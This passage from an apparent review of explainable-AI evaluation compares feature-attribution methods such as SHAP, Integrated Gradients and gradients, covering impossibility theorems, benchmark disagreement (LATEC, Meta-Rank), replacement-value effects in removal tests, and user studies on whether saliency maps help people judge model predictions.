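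None of these outcomes can substitute for the others. People may prefer a map because it looks tidy, and their trust in a model is valuable only when it is warranted. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which misleading explanations made people trust a biased model almost ten times as much as truthful explanations that revealed the bias. Choosing the explanation method that produced the most trust in that experiment would have left users with a worse understanding of the model.

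### Predicting the model and making decisions with it

Buçinca and colleagues also question whether prediction is a good stand-in for real decisions. They simulated an AI that judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content exceeded a certain share, and was right 75% of the time. It explained each decision with either four pictures of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision from the explanation. In another, a separate group of 102 judged the fat content for themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

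| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Judging meals: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging meals: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judging meals: preferred by | 37% | 63% |

Results from the prediction task did not suggest that pictures of similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes, and people's preferences reversed between the tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the prediction task takes more effort. People have to study the explanation to predict what the AI will do, but they can make a decision by skipping it and accepting the AI's recommendation. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, which probably made them pay more attention, 8 preferred the pictures, as in the prediction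 task.

This is a serious warning, but it applies less directly to Hase and Bansal's tests. Participants in the prediction task saw the explanation for the decision they were predicting, which Hase and Bansal's design avoids. Neither kind of explanation was a feature attribution, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds on either task.

Defenders of simulation tests can also reply that predicting a model's behavior is necessary for other uses of an explanation, even if it isn't sufficient. Someone who can't predict how a model responds to a change won't know which change would reverse a refusal, or which other inputs a bug affects. An explanation that doesn't improve those predictions is therefore unlikely to help with recourse or debugging, however much people like it.

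The reply is weaker when people use an explanation to check a single prediction. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' examples, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the pictures of similar meals it showed as an explanation revealed the mistake. A user could reject that recommendation without being able to predict how the AI would identify any other meal. If a developer had dropped this kind of explanation because it failed a simulation test, the user would have lost their best chance of noticing the error.

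## The case that no ranking holds until the task is named

An explanation that fails a simulation test may still help a user catch a mistake, so a ranking made for one use can mislead people who have another use in mind. Some researchers conclude that methods can't be ranked until someone names the use. Bilodeau and colleagues hold that the aim of understanding a black-box model is "not well defined without a concrete downstream task".

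In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) take a similar view, regarding explanations as statistics of a function, comparable to those that summarise a dataset. The mean and the standard deviation both summarise a list of incomes, but nobody ranks them, because one describes the typical income and the other the spread. Bordt and colleagues complain that papers on explanation algorithms rarely discuss which questions the numbers can be used to answer.

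### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues turn the user's question into a hypothesis test, a statistical method for deciding between two claims. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise her score. The null hypothesis is that it would not, and the alternative is that it would. She applies a rule to the attribution scores, such as answering yes if income has a positive attribution score. She can choose any rule, including one that uses the attribution scores of all the features or involves chance.

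Two worst-case probabilities describe how good the rule is. Sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom of the same name) is the lowest probability that she answers yes, among all the models for which yes is right. Specificity is the lowest probability that she answers no, among all the models for which no is right.

Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any other rate of guessing also gives two numbers that add up to 1. An attribution method is therefore useful for the task only if some rule based on its scores gives a larger sum. The theorem is that for complete and linear methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, no rule does:

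specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the possible models are varied enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour far away. Piecewise linear functions meet this condition, and ordinary neural networks can compute them. The second is that the question concerns only the model's behaviour near the input, while the reference input, or part of the distribution of reference inputs, lies further away.

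### Two models with the same score

Suppose there is one feature, x, whose reference value is 0, and the applicant's value is 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises with a slope of 2 until x = 0.75, then falls at the same rate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
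| Gradient | 1 | −2 |

An applicant should raise x under model A but not under model B. Model B's average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, so Integrated Gradients gives it the same score as model A. SHAP and Occlusion also score the models equally, because they compare only the outputs at 0 and 1, which are the same for both models. If the applicant decides to raise x with probability p when she sees a score of 1, her sensitivity is at most p because of model A, and her specificity is at most 1 − p because of model B.

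A standard neural network can compute Model B with only two units, as 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.75), so the model is less contrived than it may look.

### Why it holds for any number of features

The proof extends this example. Consider models that add up a separate function of each feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)

On such a model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give feature i the score gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ), where x′ is the reference input. The proof needs nothing else from completeness and linearity, and it has four steps:

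1. Take one model for which the right answer is yes and another for which it is no.
2. Leave both models unchanged near x, so that the right answers stay the same. Further away, change each gᵢ at the reference input until feature i has the same score cᵢ in both models.
3. The applicant now sees identical scores for the two models, so her rule answers yes with the same probability p for both.
4. Her sensitivity is then at most p and her specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the inequality.

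With a distribution of reference inputs, step 2 changes the average of gᵢ over the part of the distribution that lies away from x.

The numbers cᵢ can take any value, so a large score is no more reliable than a small one. Income can score 100 in a model where more income helps and also in one where it hurts. This theorem applies to methods because they are complete and linear, whereas the conflict Fokkema and colleagues found between recourse and robustness applies to every continuous attribution method.

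The gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes model A from model B. But it describes only the effect of a very small change in the input. Let model C equal model A up to x = 1.05 and then fall with a slope of −2. At x = 1 both have a gradient of 1, yet raising x by 0.5 increases model A's output to 1.5 and reduces model C's to 0.15. An applicant who plans to raise her income by half therefore needs something other than the gradient.

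*Prospector Heads* (2024), which introduces an attribution method for large models, cites the theorem as a reason to avoid completeness and linearity. Avoiding these properties removes one obstacle, but a method without completeness can still fail, as model C shows.

### Trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not establish how well these methods work on networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on neural networks trained on real data, using the tasks of recourse and spurious-feature detection. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance almost throughout, meaning sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1. Simpler methods that depend only on the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did better on images.

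The results on tabular data are the best evidence that the theorem matters in practice, because nobody designed those networks to make SHAP fail. The results on images are harder to interpret because simple local methods failed there too. The theorem does not apply to those methods, so completeness and linearity can't be the whole explanation.

SHAP looked better in Zhou and colleagues' test with planted features. But the networks in that test depended almost entirely on the planted feature, and the test added up scores over a large region. When a network uses many features a little, as ordinary networks do, it is harder to tell from one feature's score whether the network would respond to a change in that feature.

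### Querying the model directly

An applicant who wants to know how a higher income would affect the model's output can change the income in the input and run the model again. A single evaluation at x = 1.1 distinguishes model A from model B, and one at x = 1.5 distinguishes model A from model C. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients once the task is defined.

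When many changes are possible, the user can try a random sample of them. Suppose 5% of the changes within an applicant's reach would get her the loan. The probability that 100 random trials all miss them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. In general, if a fraction q of the changes would succeed, n trials all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability rises as q gets smaller, so this test can also fail when a model gives good outcomes only in a very small region of possible changes.

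More evaluations make the answer more reliable but take more computation. The 100 trials above require 100 evaluations of the model, which is far more than the gradient requires but far fewer than SHAP does. An exact Shapley calculation for ten features covers 1,024 subsets, and averaging each subset over 20 reference inputs takes 20,480 evaluations.

Direct querying has two practical limits. The user needs access to the model, which a bank's customer usually lacks, although the bank could run the queries for her. The user also needs to know what to test. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark can add the watermark to a thousand pictures and count how many predictions change, but a developer who has never noticed the watermark won't think to run this test. A saliency map might draw attention to it. The argument for direct querying is therefore strongest when the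 user already has a suspicion to test, and it is little help in deciding which method is best at suggesting one.

### Each method fits the model under its own kind of change

The theorem concerns complete and linear methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reach a similar conclusion for a broader group. They show that eight methods all do the same thing: they fit a linear model g to the original model f on altered versions of the input. In symbols, the explanation is the g that minimises

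E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

where ξ is a random change to the input x and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. The methods differ in the changes they use and in whether they match the model's outputs or its slopes. With a reference input of zero, they compare as follows:

| Method | Change to the input | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
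| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with numbers close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Set random features to zero, favouring small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Set random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switch single features | Outputs |

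Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLift do not fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the model under one kind of change, its error is at least d under some other kind.

Model B shows how this works between x = 0 and x = 1.5. The best single line is flat at 0.75, and it is off by 0.75 at both ends and at the peak, so d = 0.75. The gradient and Integrated Gradients each give a line that is right about the changes it was fitted to but badly wrong elsewhere. The gradient at x = 1 corresponds to y = 3 − 2x, which is exact from 0.75 to 1.5 but off by 3 at x = 0. Integrated Gradients corresponds to y = x, which is exact at 0 and 1 but off by 1.5 at x = 1.5.

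On its own, the theorem is not very surprising, since it amounts to saying that no straight line can follow a curve everywhere. The inputs with the large error might also be ones that no user cares about. Han and colleagues' experiments add more. They trained neural networks to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and late payments from 24 features of a home-equity borrower. They explained 100 predictions from each dataset, then altered the features with the lowest scores, which should barely change the output.

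When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. The pattern held on both datasets and when they altered the features with the highest scores. The choice of replacement therefore largely decides which group of methods does best, which is a serious problem for ranking methods with a removal test.

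Han and colleagues do offer a rule for choosing without a task. An explanation of a linear model should recover the model's coefficients. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. For features that are either present or absent, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion.

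The rule is less neutral than it looks, because requiring the coefficient favours the applicant who is thinking of saving a little more over the auditor, who needs the coefficient times the value. Han and colleagues also leave the user to choose the kind of change that suits the context.

### How much depends on the worst case

The most natural objection to Bilodeau and colleagues is that real models rarely behave like model B. Their inequality covers every model in the class, including ones that training would never produce. They also prove an average-case result, but the average depends on which models one considers likely, and nobody knows the right distribution for trained networks.

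It is possible to work out how smooth a model has to be for the problem to go away. Take one feature at a distance D from the reference input, and suppose the slope changes by at most β per unit of x. The slope at the input then differs from the average slope by at most βD/2. Since Integrated Gradients' score is D times the average slope, its sign is guaranteed to match the sign of the slope if

|score| > βD²/2

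In the example, the score and the distance are both 1, so any β below 2 is enough. Model B fails because its slope jumps from 2 to −2 at a single point. The condition becomes much harder to meet as D grows, so a distant reference input, such as an all-black image, is a poor choice for questions about small changes.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove more general results of this kind. They start with all the models that a user considers possible, keep those that agree with the prediction she received, and then keep only those that would also have produced the explanation. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the models that matched the prediction alone. An uninformative explanation does not rule out any pattern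 of predictions on other inputs that was possible before.

The gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even if its steepness is limited. It becomes informative when there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth is limited. In the uninformative cases, collecting explanations for any finite number of additional inputs does not help. So the gradient's advantage over SHAP in the example of models A and B also depends on knowing something about the model.

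"Uninformative" here means that the user can rule out nothing with certainty. She might still reasonably consider smooth models more likely than jagged ones, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work. "Informative" is a low bar. Their proof for SHAP relies on samples that use up all the leaves of a tree, and a tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves. Ruling out some pattern of predictions on a million inputs would be little help to an applicant.

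### A reply in defence of SHAP

In response to the impossibility theorem, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP succeeds on every question about a set of models exactly when none of those models contains feature interactions. In their view, these interactions are the common cause of the separate SHAP failures that critics have collected.

But models A and B have only one feature, so nothing can interact, and their SHAP scores at x = 1 are still equal. The results are compatible because Enouen and Liu allow the user to see SHAP scores for every value of the feature. At x = 1.1, SHAP gives 1.1 for model A and 0.8 for model B, so a plot of the scores against x rises for A and falls for B. A data scientist who plots SHAP values for a whole dataset can often see this difference, but an applicant who receives one list of scores can't. Computing the plot requires evaluating the model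 at other values of x, so in this example the extra information comes from those evaluations.

Further support comes from Günther and colleagues, who find SHAP uninformative even for models without interactions if each feature's contribution can be an arbitrarily deep tree and the user sees only finitely many explanations.

Enouen and Liu also propose a practical check using a generalised additive model (GAM), which predicts by adding up a separate curve for each feature. If a GAM trained on the same data is as accurate as the black-box model, or can easily imitate its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. A GAM can match the black-box model on many tabular datasets, but they found a large gap between the two on a task of classifying birds in photographs.

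The check is somewhat too lenient by Enouen and Liu's own theorems. When features are correlated, SHAP fails on some models that GAMs can represent, because Enouen and Liu also count overlapping information between features as an interaction. Equal accuracy is also weak evidence, since two models can be equally accurate and work differently. Imitating the model's predictions is a better test than matching its accuracy.

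Someone with a GAM as accurate as the network could use the GAM instead and read its curves. Jessica (2023), in *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, a blog post about a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, makes the general point that guarantees exist for simple models, which people least need explained.

Practitioners may find this argument too strict. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay by the writer of a book on SHAP, argues that a method can do more good than harm even if researchers can construct cases where it misleads. It points out that plots of SHAP values for linear models and GAMs reproduce the models' own curves. In the writer's experience, different methods also usually give a coherent picture of a model. The writer admits that this evidence is anecdotal and that measuring the net benefit would require a representative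 sample of real uses. Agreement between methods also doesn't test whether a particular conclusion is right. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments do, although they aren't a representative sample either.

### Questions that favour the other methods

As Bilodeau and colleagues define them, recourse and the detection of spurious features depend on how the model behaves near the input, so methods that examine the model there have an advantage. The auditor's question of how much the applicant's savings contributed also depends on the model's output at the reference input.

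The right answer to the auditor's question is 1 for both models A and B, because the output is 1 with the savings and 0 without them. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give 1. The gradient gives −2 for model B, which has the wrong sign. The theorem does not cover this question, because it assumes that the answer depends only on the model's behaviour near the input. A benchmark of auditors' questions could therefore rank SHAP above the gradient, while a benchmark of applicants' questions could rank it below.

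This objection limits what the theorem shows about SHAP, but it supports the wider claim that methods can't be ranked until the task is named. It also doesn't make SHAP the natural choice for every auditor. With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients can divide the same sum differently, as the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) showed. An auditor who cares about one feature can again query the model directly, by setting that feature to its reference value and leaving the others unchanged.

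### Supplying the missing information

A developer who has to provide explanations before knowing who will read them could state the explanations' limits. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation, with information about its stability and plain instructions on what the reader may conclude. Readers tend to draw intuitive conclusions from an explanation, and these may be wrong when the model is complex.

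Their loan example uses a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed input that would get a different decision. The model, a decision tree trained on German credit data, refused an applicant who had no savings, and the explanation suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. The card states that this will still work if she saves more, but not if she opens a checking account. It also states that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the decision, while her housing makes no difference.

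To write that card, Günther and colleagues had to work out where the tree's decision stays the same, which required knowing more about the model than the explanation provides. They also wrote it for a loan applicant who intends to reapply. An auditor checking the bank for discrimination would need to know different things about the same tree, so the provider would have to anticipate her question and write another card.

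## Do the automatic scores agree on a ranking?

If the automatic metrics all ranked the same attribution method highest, a developer who can't anticipate every reader's question could still use it as a sensible default. The choice matters because the methods produce different maps. Nieradzik and colleagues compared the maps of many methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average correlation between two methods' maps was 0.48 on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and only 0.22 on ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent one.

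### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

Klein and colleagues built LATEC, a benchmark with enough metrics to test for agreement: 11 for faithfulness, 6 for robustness and 3 for complexity. They applied 17 methods to images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object's surface as a set of points. For each kind of data, they used three datasets and three networks. Some methods don't run on every network, which left 378 combinations of method, dataset and network. With 20 metrics, that makes 7,560 combinations, each with 50 scores.

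The raw scores come in different units, so Klein and colleagues compared ranks. They took one method on one dataset and network, collected its ranks from all the metrics for one criterion, and tested whether those ranks varied significantly less than random ones would. They used a lenient threshold that about 10% of random rankings would pass.

On images, Expected Gradients, KernelSHAP and DeepLift SHAP (which averages DeepLift scores over several reference inputs) passed in a large majority of cases. Occlusion, Gradient × Input, DeepLift and Score-CAM (a variant of Grad-CAM that needs no gradients) passed in only about 27% of them.

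Even 27% probably overstates the agreement about faithfulness and robustness. It is an average over the three criteria, weighted by their number of metrics, and complexity has 15% of the weight. The complexity metrics agreed almost every time. If they always did, they would contribute 15 of the 27 points, and the pass rate for the other two criteria would be (27 − 15)/85, or about 14%, which is barely more than chance.

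A test on 6 or 11 ranks can miss moderate agreement, so failing the test doesn't prove that the ranks are random. But Occlusion's 11 faithfulness ranks on images look random. Their standard deviation is 5.1, close to the 4.9 expected for random ranks between 1 and 17.

KernelSHAP ranked poorly on most of the metrics. This may be because Klein and colleagues used only 10 altered copies of each image to estimate scores for about 200 patches. They ran LIME with the same number of copies, and it had the worst average faithfulness rank on images but the best on point clouds, where it had to estimate scores for about 1,000 points. Estimates from so few copies must be very noisy, so a developer can't conclude much about LIME from either rank.

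### Averaging the ranks

Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients because it ranked near the top for both faithfulness and robustness, although no method was best on every measure. The table compares the average ranks of Expected Gradients and DeepLift SHAP on images (1 is best, 17 is worst).

| | Expected Gradients | DeepLift SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 5.7 | 4.8 |
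| Robustness | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Complexity | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of faithfulness and robustness | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Average of all three | 9.0 | 6.5 |

Expected Gradients ranks first if faithfulness and robustness count equally and complexity doesn't count. DeepLift SHAP ranks first on faithfulness alone, and also when all three criteria count equally. It overtakes Expected Gradients when complexity gets only about 12% of the total weight and faithfulness and robustness split the rest equally. The benchmark can't determine these weights. The radiologist in Boggust and colleagues' interviews, who wanted the same map every time, would weight robustness heavily, while the biologist who wanted few highlighted features would care more about complexity.

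The complexity ranks are also the least trustworthy part of the table, because the metrics don't account for how pixels are grouped. All three metrics share this flaw, so their near-perfect agreement is not evidence that they are right. LRP ranked first on all three, but its average rank for faithfulness was only 12.5, which Klein and colleagues attribute to LRP leaving out important pixels. They advise caution with the complexity results and suggest new metrics or studies with users.

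The case for Expected Gradients is also weaker outside images. On point clouds, where LATEC compares 14 methods, Expected Gradients had an average rank of 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness. A method ranked at random would average 7.5.

### Why the metrics disagree

Some metrics resemble the methods they rank. Region perturbation, one of LATEC's removal tests, replaces patches of an image, much as Occlusion does. Occlusion ranked third on that test but 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping, which remove individual pixels. Klein and colleagues explain that Occlusion scores whole patches, so it can't distinguish the pixels within one.

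Many of the metrics also resemble each other, and deletion, insertion and pixel flipping tend to produce similar rankings. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues designed to avoid out-of-distribution inputs, produces rankings that correlate negatively with those of the other three. If ROAD fixes a real fault in the older tests, a researcher who used only those tests would be falsely reassured by their agreement.

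Averaging the metrics doesn't show which ones to trust. Six of the 11 faithfulness metrics remove or restore features step by step, and each has equal weight in the average. Adding another test similar to deletion would raise the average of every method that does well on deletion, without providing new evidence that those methods are faithful.

A metric can also work badly on a particular dataset. One of LATEC's faithfulness metrics checks whether images with similar maps get the same predicted class. Klein and colleagues point out that a sample of 50 or 100 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, will almost never include several from one class. On images, LRP ranked first on this metric and LRP Attention, a method for networks that use attention weights, ranked last, although LRP Attention ranked first on ROAD.

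Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another, and some depended strongly on settings their designers had not documented. They recommend using several metrics and reporting where the metrics disagree.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement can arise without faulty measurement. Anyone designing a faithfulness metric has to choose which altered inputs to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the model doesn't settle these choices. If they are right, averaging 11 metrics won't reveal the true ranking, because averaging cancels random errors in measuring one quantity, and these metrics measure several.

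### Changing the network and the dataset

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) present Meta-Rank, a benchmark that uses one kind of removal test to compare eight methods across six convolutional networks and four datasets. The test removes either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. They didn't train every network on every dataset, so there are 26 test cases. For a subset of these, they computed the rank correlation between pairs of rankings and called a correlation above 0.8 strong.

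| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

With VGG-19, for instance, Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but was third from last on photographs of food. ROAD didn't solve the problem. When Duan and colleagues used it on four of the cases, no two rankings were strongly correlated.

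The threshold of 0.8 is fairly strict for eight methods. If dᵢ is the difference between method i's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 1 − Σ dᵢ² / 84

Suppose one method falls from first to fifth and the next four each move up one place. The squared rank changes then sum to 4² + 4 × 1² = 20, so the correlation is 0.76 and no longer counts as strong. A developer who wanted the best method would care about that fall, but much of the order would be the same.

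The rankings barely changed within a single training run, when Duan and colleagues compared versions of a network saved after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data. Random error in the test is therefore unlikely to explain the large differences between networks. But those differences needn't mean that the methods' faithfulness changes, because networks may also respond differently to blank pixels. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this effect varies from case to case, but hope that it partly cancels out over many cases. That would happen only if the effect didn't consistently favour the same methods.

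To get one leaderboard from the 26 rankings, they give each method a score κ. If P is the share of cases in which method p beats method q, then ideally

κₚ − κ_q = log(P / (1 − P))

Gradient × Input came first with a score of 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. The difference of 0.25 corresponds to P = 0.56, so Gradient × Input wins slightly more than half of its direct comparisons with Integrated Gradients. The order at the bottom is clearer. Deconvolution, an early relative of Guided Backpropagation, scored −3.97, and Guided Grad-CAM, just above it, scored −0.97, which corresponds to Deconvolution losing about 95% of their direct comparisons.

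### Why LATEC's rankings look more consistent

Klein and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They report that a method usually keeps its rank across datasets and networks, as long as the kind of data stays the same. Both teams used ImageNet and the same collection of satellite images, so the datasets probably don't explain the difference.

The main reason is probably that Klein and colleagues mostly compared ranks averaged over many metrics, which fluctuate less than rankings from a single test. They also set no threshold like 0.8. They describe the correlations between networks as positive, but a correlation of 0.6 would also be positive, and Duan and colleagues would not count it as strong.

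The choice of methods also affects how well the rankings agree. LATEC includes methods that nearly always rank near the bottom on images, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, and a few of these are enough to make two rankings correlate. Most of the eight methods in Meta-Rank have closer scores, so small changes reorder them. Meta-Rank also includes LRP, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. In LATEC's results, the first two and the Grad-CAM family were among the methods whose ranks changed most between networks.

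Klein and colleagues have published all their scores, so someone could check these explanations by computing Meta-Rank's correlations for one LATEC metric at a time. If averaging is the main reason, a developer can expect average ranks to carry over roughly to a similar network, but not the result of a single removal test.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) supports the concern about networks. It compares 11 methods on three networks, using ImageNet and ten medical datasets. The rankings varied considerably with the network's architecture and with what it was trained to do, and different methods did best on faithfulness, robustness and locating the right region. The study omits a pneumonia dataset because the metrics varied too much on it, which would tend to make the results look more consistent than they are.

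### What replaces a removed pixel

The ranking of methods can depend on the replacement value, even when the network, dataset and removal test stay the same. For example, the model f = 2a + b outputs 6 at a = 1 and b = 4. The gradient gives a score of 2 to a and 1 to b, so the deletion test replaces a first. Gradient × Input gives 2 to a and 4 to b, so the test replaces b first. The table shows the outputs after one and two replacements, followed by the deletion score, which is their average (lower is better).

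| Change to each feature | a first (gradient) | b first (Gradient × Input) |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | 4, 0: **2.00** | 2, 0: **1.00** |
| Subtract 0.5 | 5, 4.5: **4.75** | 5.5, 4.5: **5.00** |
| Add 0.5 | 7, 7.5: **7.25** | 6.5, 7.5: **7.00** |

Gradient × Input scores better when features are set to zero, because b contributes 4 to the output and a only 2. The gradient scores better when the same amount is subtracted from either feature, because the output responds twice as strongly to a as to b.

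*Back to the Baseline* generalises this to all linear models. It proves that when the replacement value is zero, methods that order features by weight times value get the best deletion score. These include Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE. It also states that when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, the gradient and SmoothGrad, which order features by weight alone, get the best score.

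The statement about noise has the direction wrong. Noise between 0 and 1 adds 0.5 on average, so changing the feature with the largest weight first raises the output fastest and gives the worst deletion score, as the last row of the table shows. The statement would be correct if the test subtracted the noise. It is still true that when the test shifts every feature by the same average amount, the best order depends only on the weights, not the features' values.

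*Back to the Baseline* shows that the problem also affects real networks. It tests more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 with 11 replacement values, including black, random noise, the average colour and shuffled pixels. Deletion's ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement value that the paper warns that someone could choose the value to favour a particular method. Han and colleagues found a similar split on tabular data between setting features to zero and adding noise.

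The choice of replacement value could also affect the benchmarks. The top three methods in Meta-Rank are Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. On a linear model with a reference input of zero, all three order features by weight times value, so a removal test that sets pixels to zero would favour them. In LATEC, pixel flipping replaces pixels with black, region perturbation replaces them with random noise, and another removal test uses the average colour. Some of the disagreement between LATEC's metrics may therefore come from the replacement values rather than the ideas behind the tests.

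### Why insertion looks stable

Insertion's ranking on ResNet-50 changed much less with the replacement value, but *Back to the Baseline* argues that this stability is misleading. The paper measured how unusual each altered image was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from out-of-distribution images, whereas 80% of the area under the deletion curve came from images that were mostly still close to the training data.

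The difference arises because the two tests start from different images. Most of the area under the deletion curve accumulates early, while the photograph is still largely intact. A method that does well on insertion also raises the output early, so much of the area under its insertion curve comes from images that are still mostly blank, blurred or noisy.

*Back to the Baseline* suggests that insertion rewards methods for quickly making the image look normal to the network again, regardless of what fills the rest of the image. That would explain the stable ranking, but the paper infers this from the distances and does not test it separately. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, insertion's ranking also depended more on the replacement value.

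Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't make the ranking stable. An earlier study found this combined score more stable, but its ranking also changed when *Back to the Baseline* tested a wider range of replacement values. Researchers still use the combined score. For example, it is the main measure of faithfulness in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026).

A good replacement value should remove information without making the image an unusual input for the network. None of the 11 did both well, and those that removed more information tended to make the images more unusual. With some values, the network confidently assigned a class even to images that contained nothing else, so it wasn't treating those values as empty.

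Filling the gap with a realistic picture has a different problem, since it can put back what the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution method correctly marks the snow. The test removes the snow, and an image generator fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output for "husky" stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score.

*Back to the Baseline* proposes making a replacement image for each network. A program adjusts the image until the network's second-to-last layer outputs values as close to zero as possible, so the last layer receives almost no information about any class. This image gave a better balance between removing information and keeping images familiar. Showing that the resulting ranking is correct would still require a comparison with planted ground truth.

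### Different benchmarks, different winners

Different methods did best in each large comparison. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) describes a study by Li and colleagues in which RISE and Grad-CAM did well on most metrics, though neither was consistently best. Nieradzik and colleagues ranked SmoothGrad first, Duan and colleagues Gradient × Input, and Klein and colleagues Expected Gradients.

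These results conflict less than they seem to, because the top-ranked methods rarely appeared in the same study. Klein and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier studies and found that none had tested Expected Gradients. LATEC doesn't include RISE, and Meta-Rank doesn't include Expected Gradients, RISE or SmoothGrad.

Where the comparisons overlap, they sometimes contradict each other. Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad's averaging to other methods and found no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness. But in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, two variants of SmoothGrad scored far better than all the other methods, perhaps partly because of the shape of the areas they selected for removal.

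## Do the automatic scores predict how well people do?

If a single automatic metric predicted which explanations help people most, developers could use it in place of a user study for every new method, even if other metrics disagreed with it. Several teams have looked for such a metric by scoring explanations automatically and testing people with the same explanations.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

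In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people photographs labelled by ResNet-34, an image classifier, and asked whether each label was right. The photographs came from ImageNet or from a harder set covering 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence score, and every group but one also saw one kind of visual aid.

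Two of the aids were attribution maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that keeps the classifier most confident. The third was a heatmap marking the most prominent object in the picture, made by a separate network without using the classifier. The last was a set of three similar training images with the same label.

| Visual aid | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
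|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM, and the three heatmaps did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with no aid. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, likewise found that saliency maps were inferior to plain confidence scores in most comparisons.

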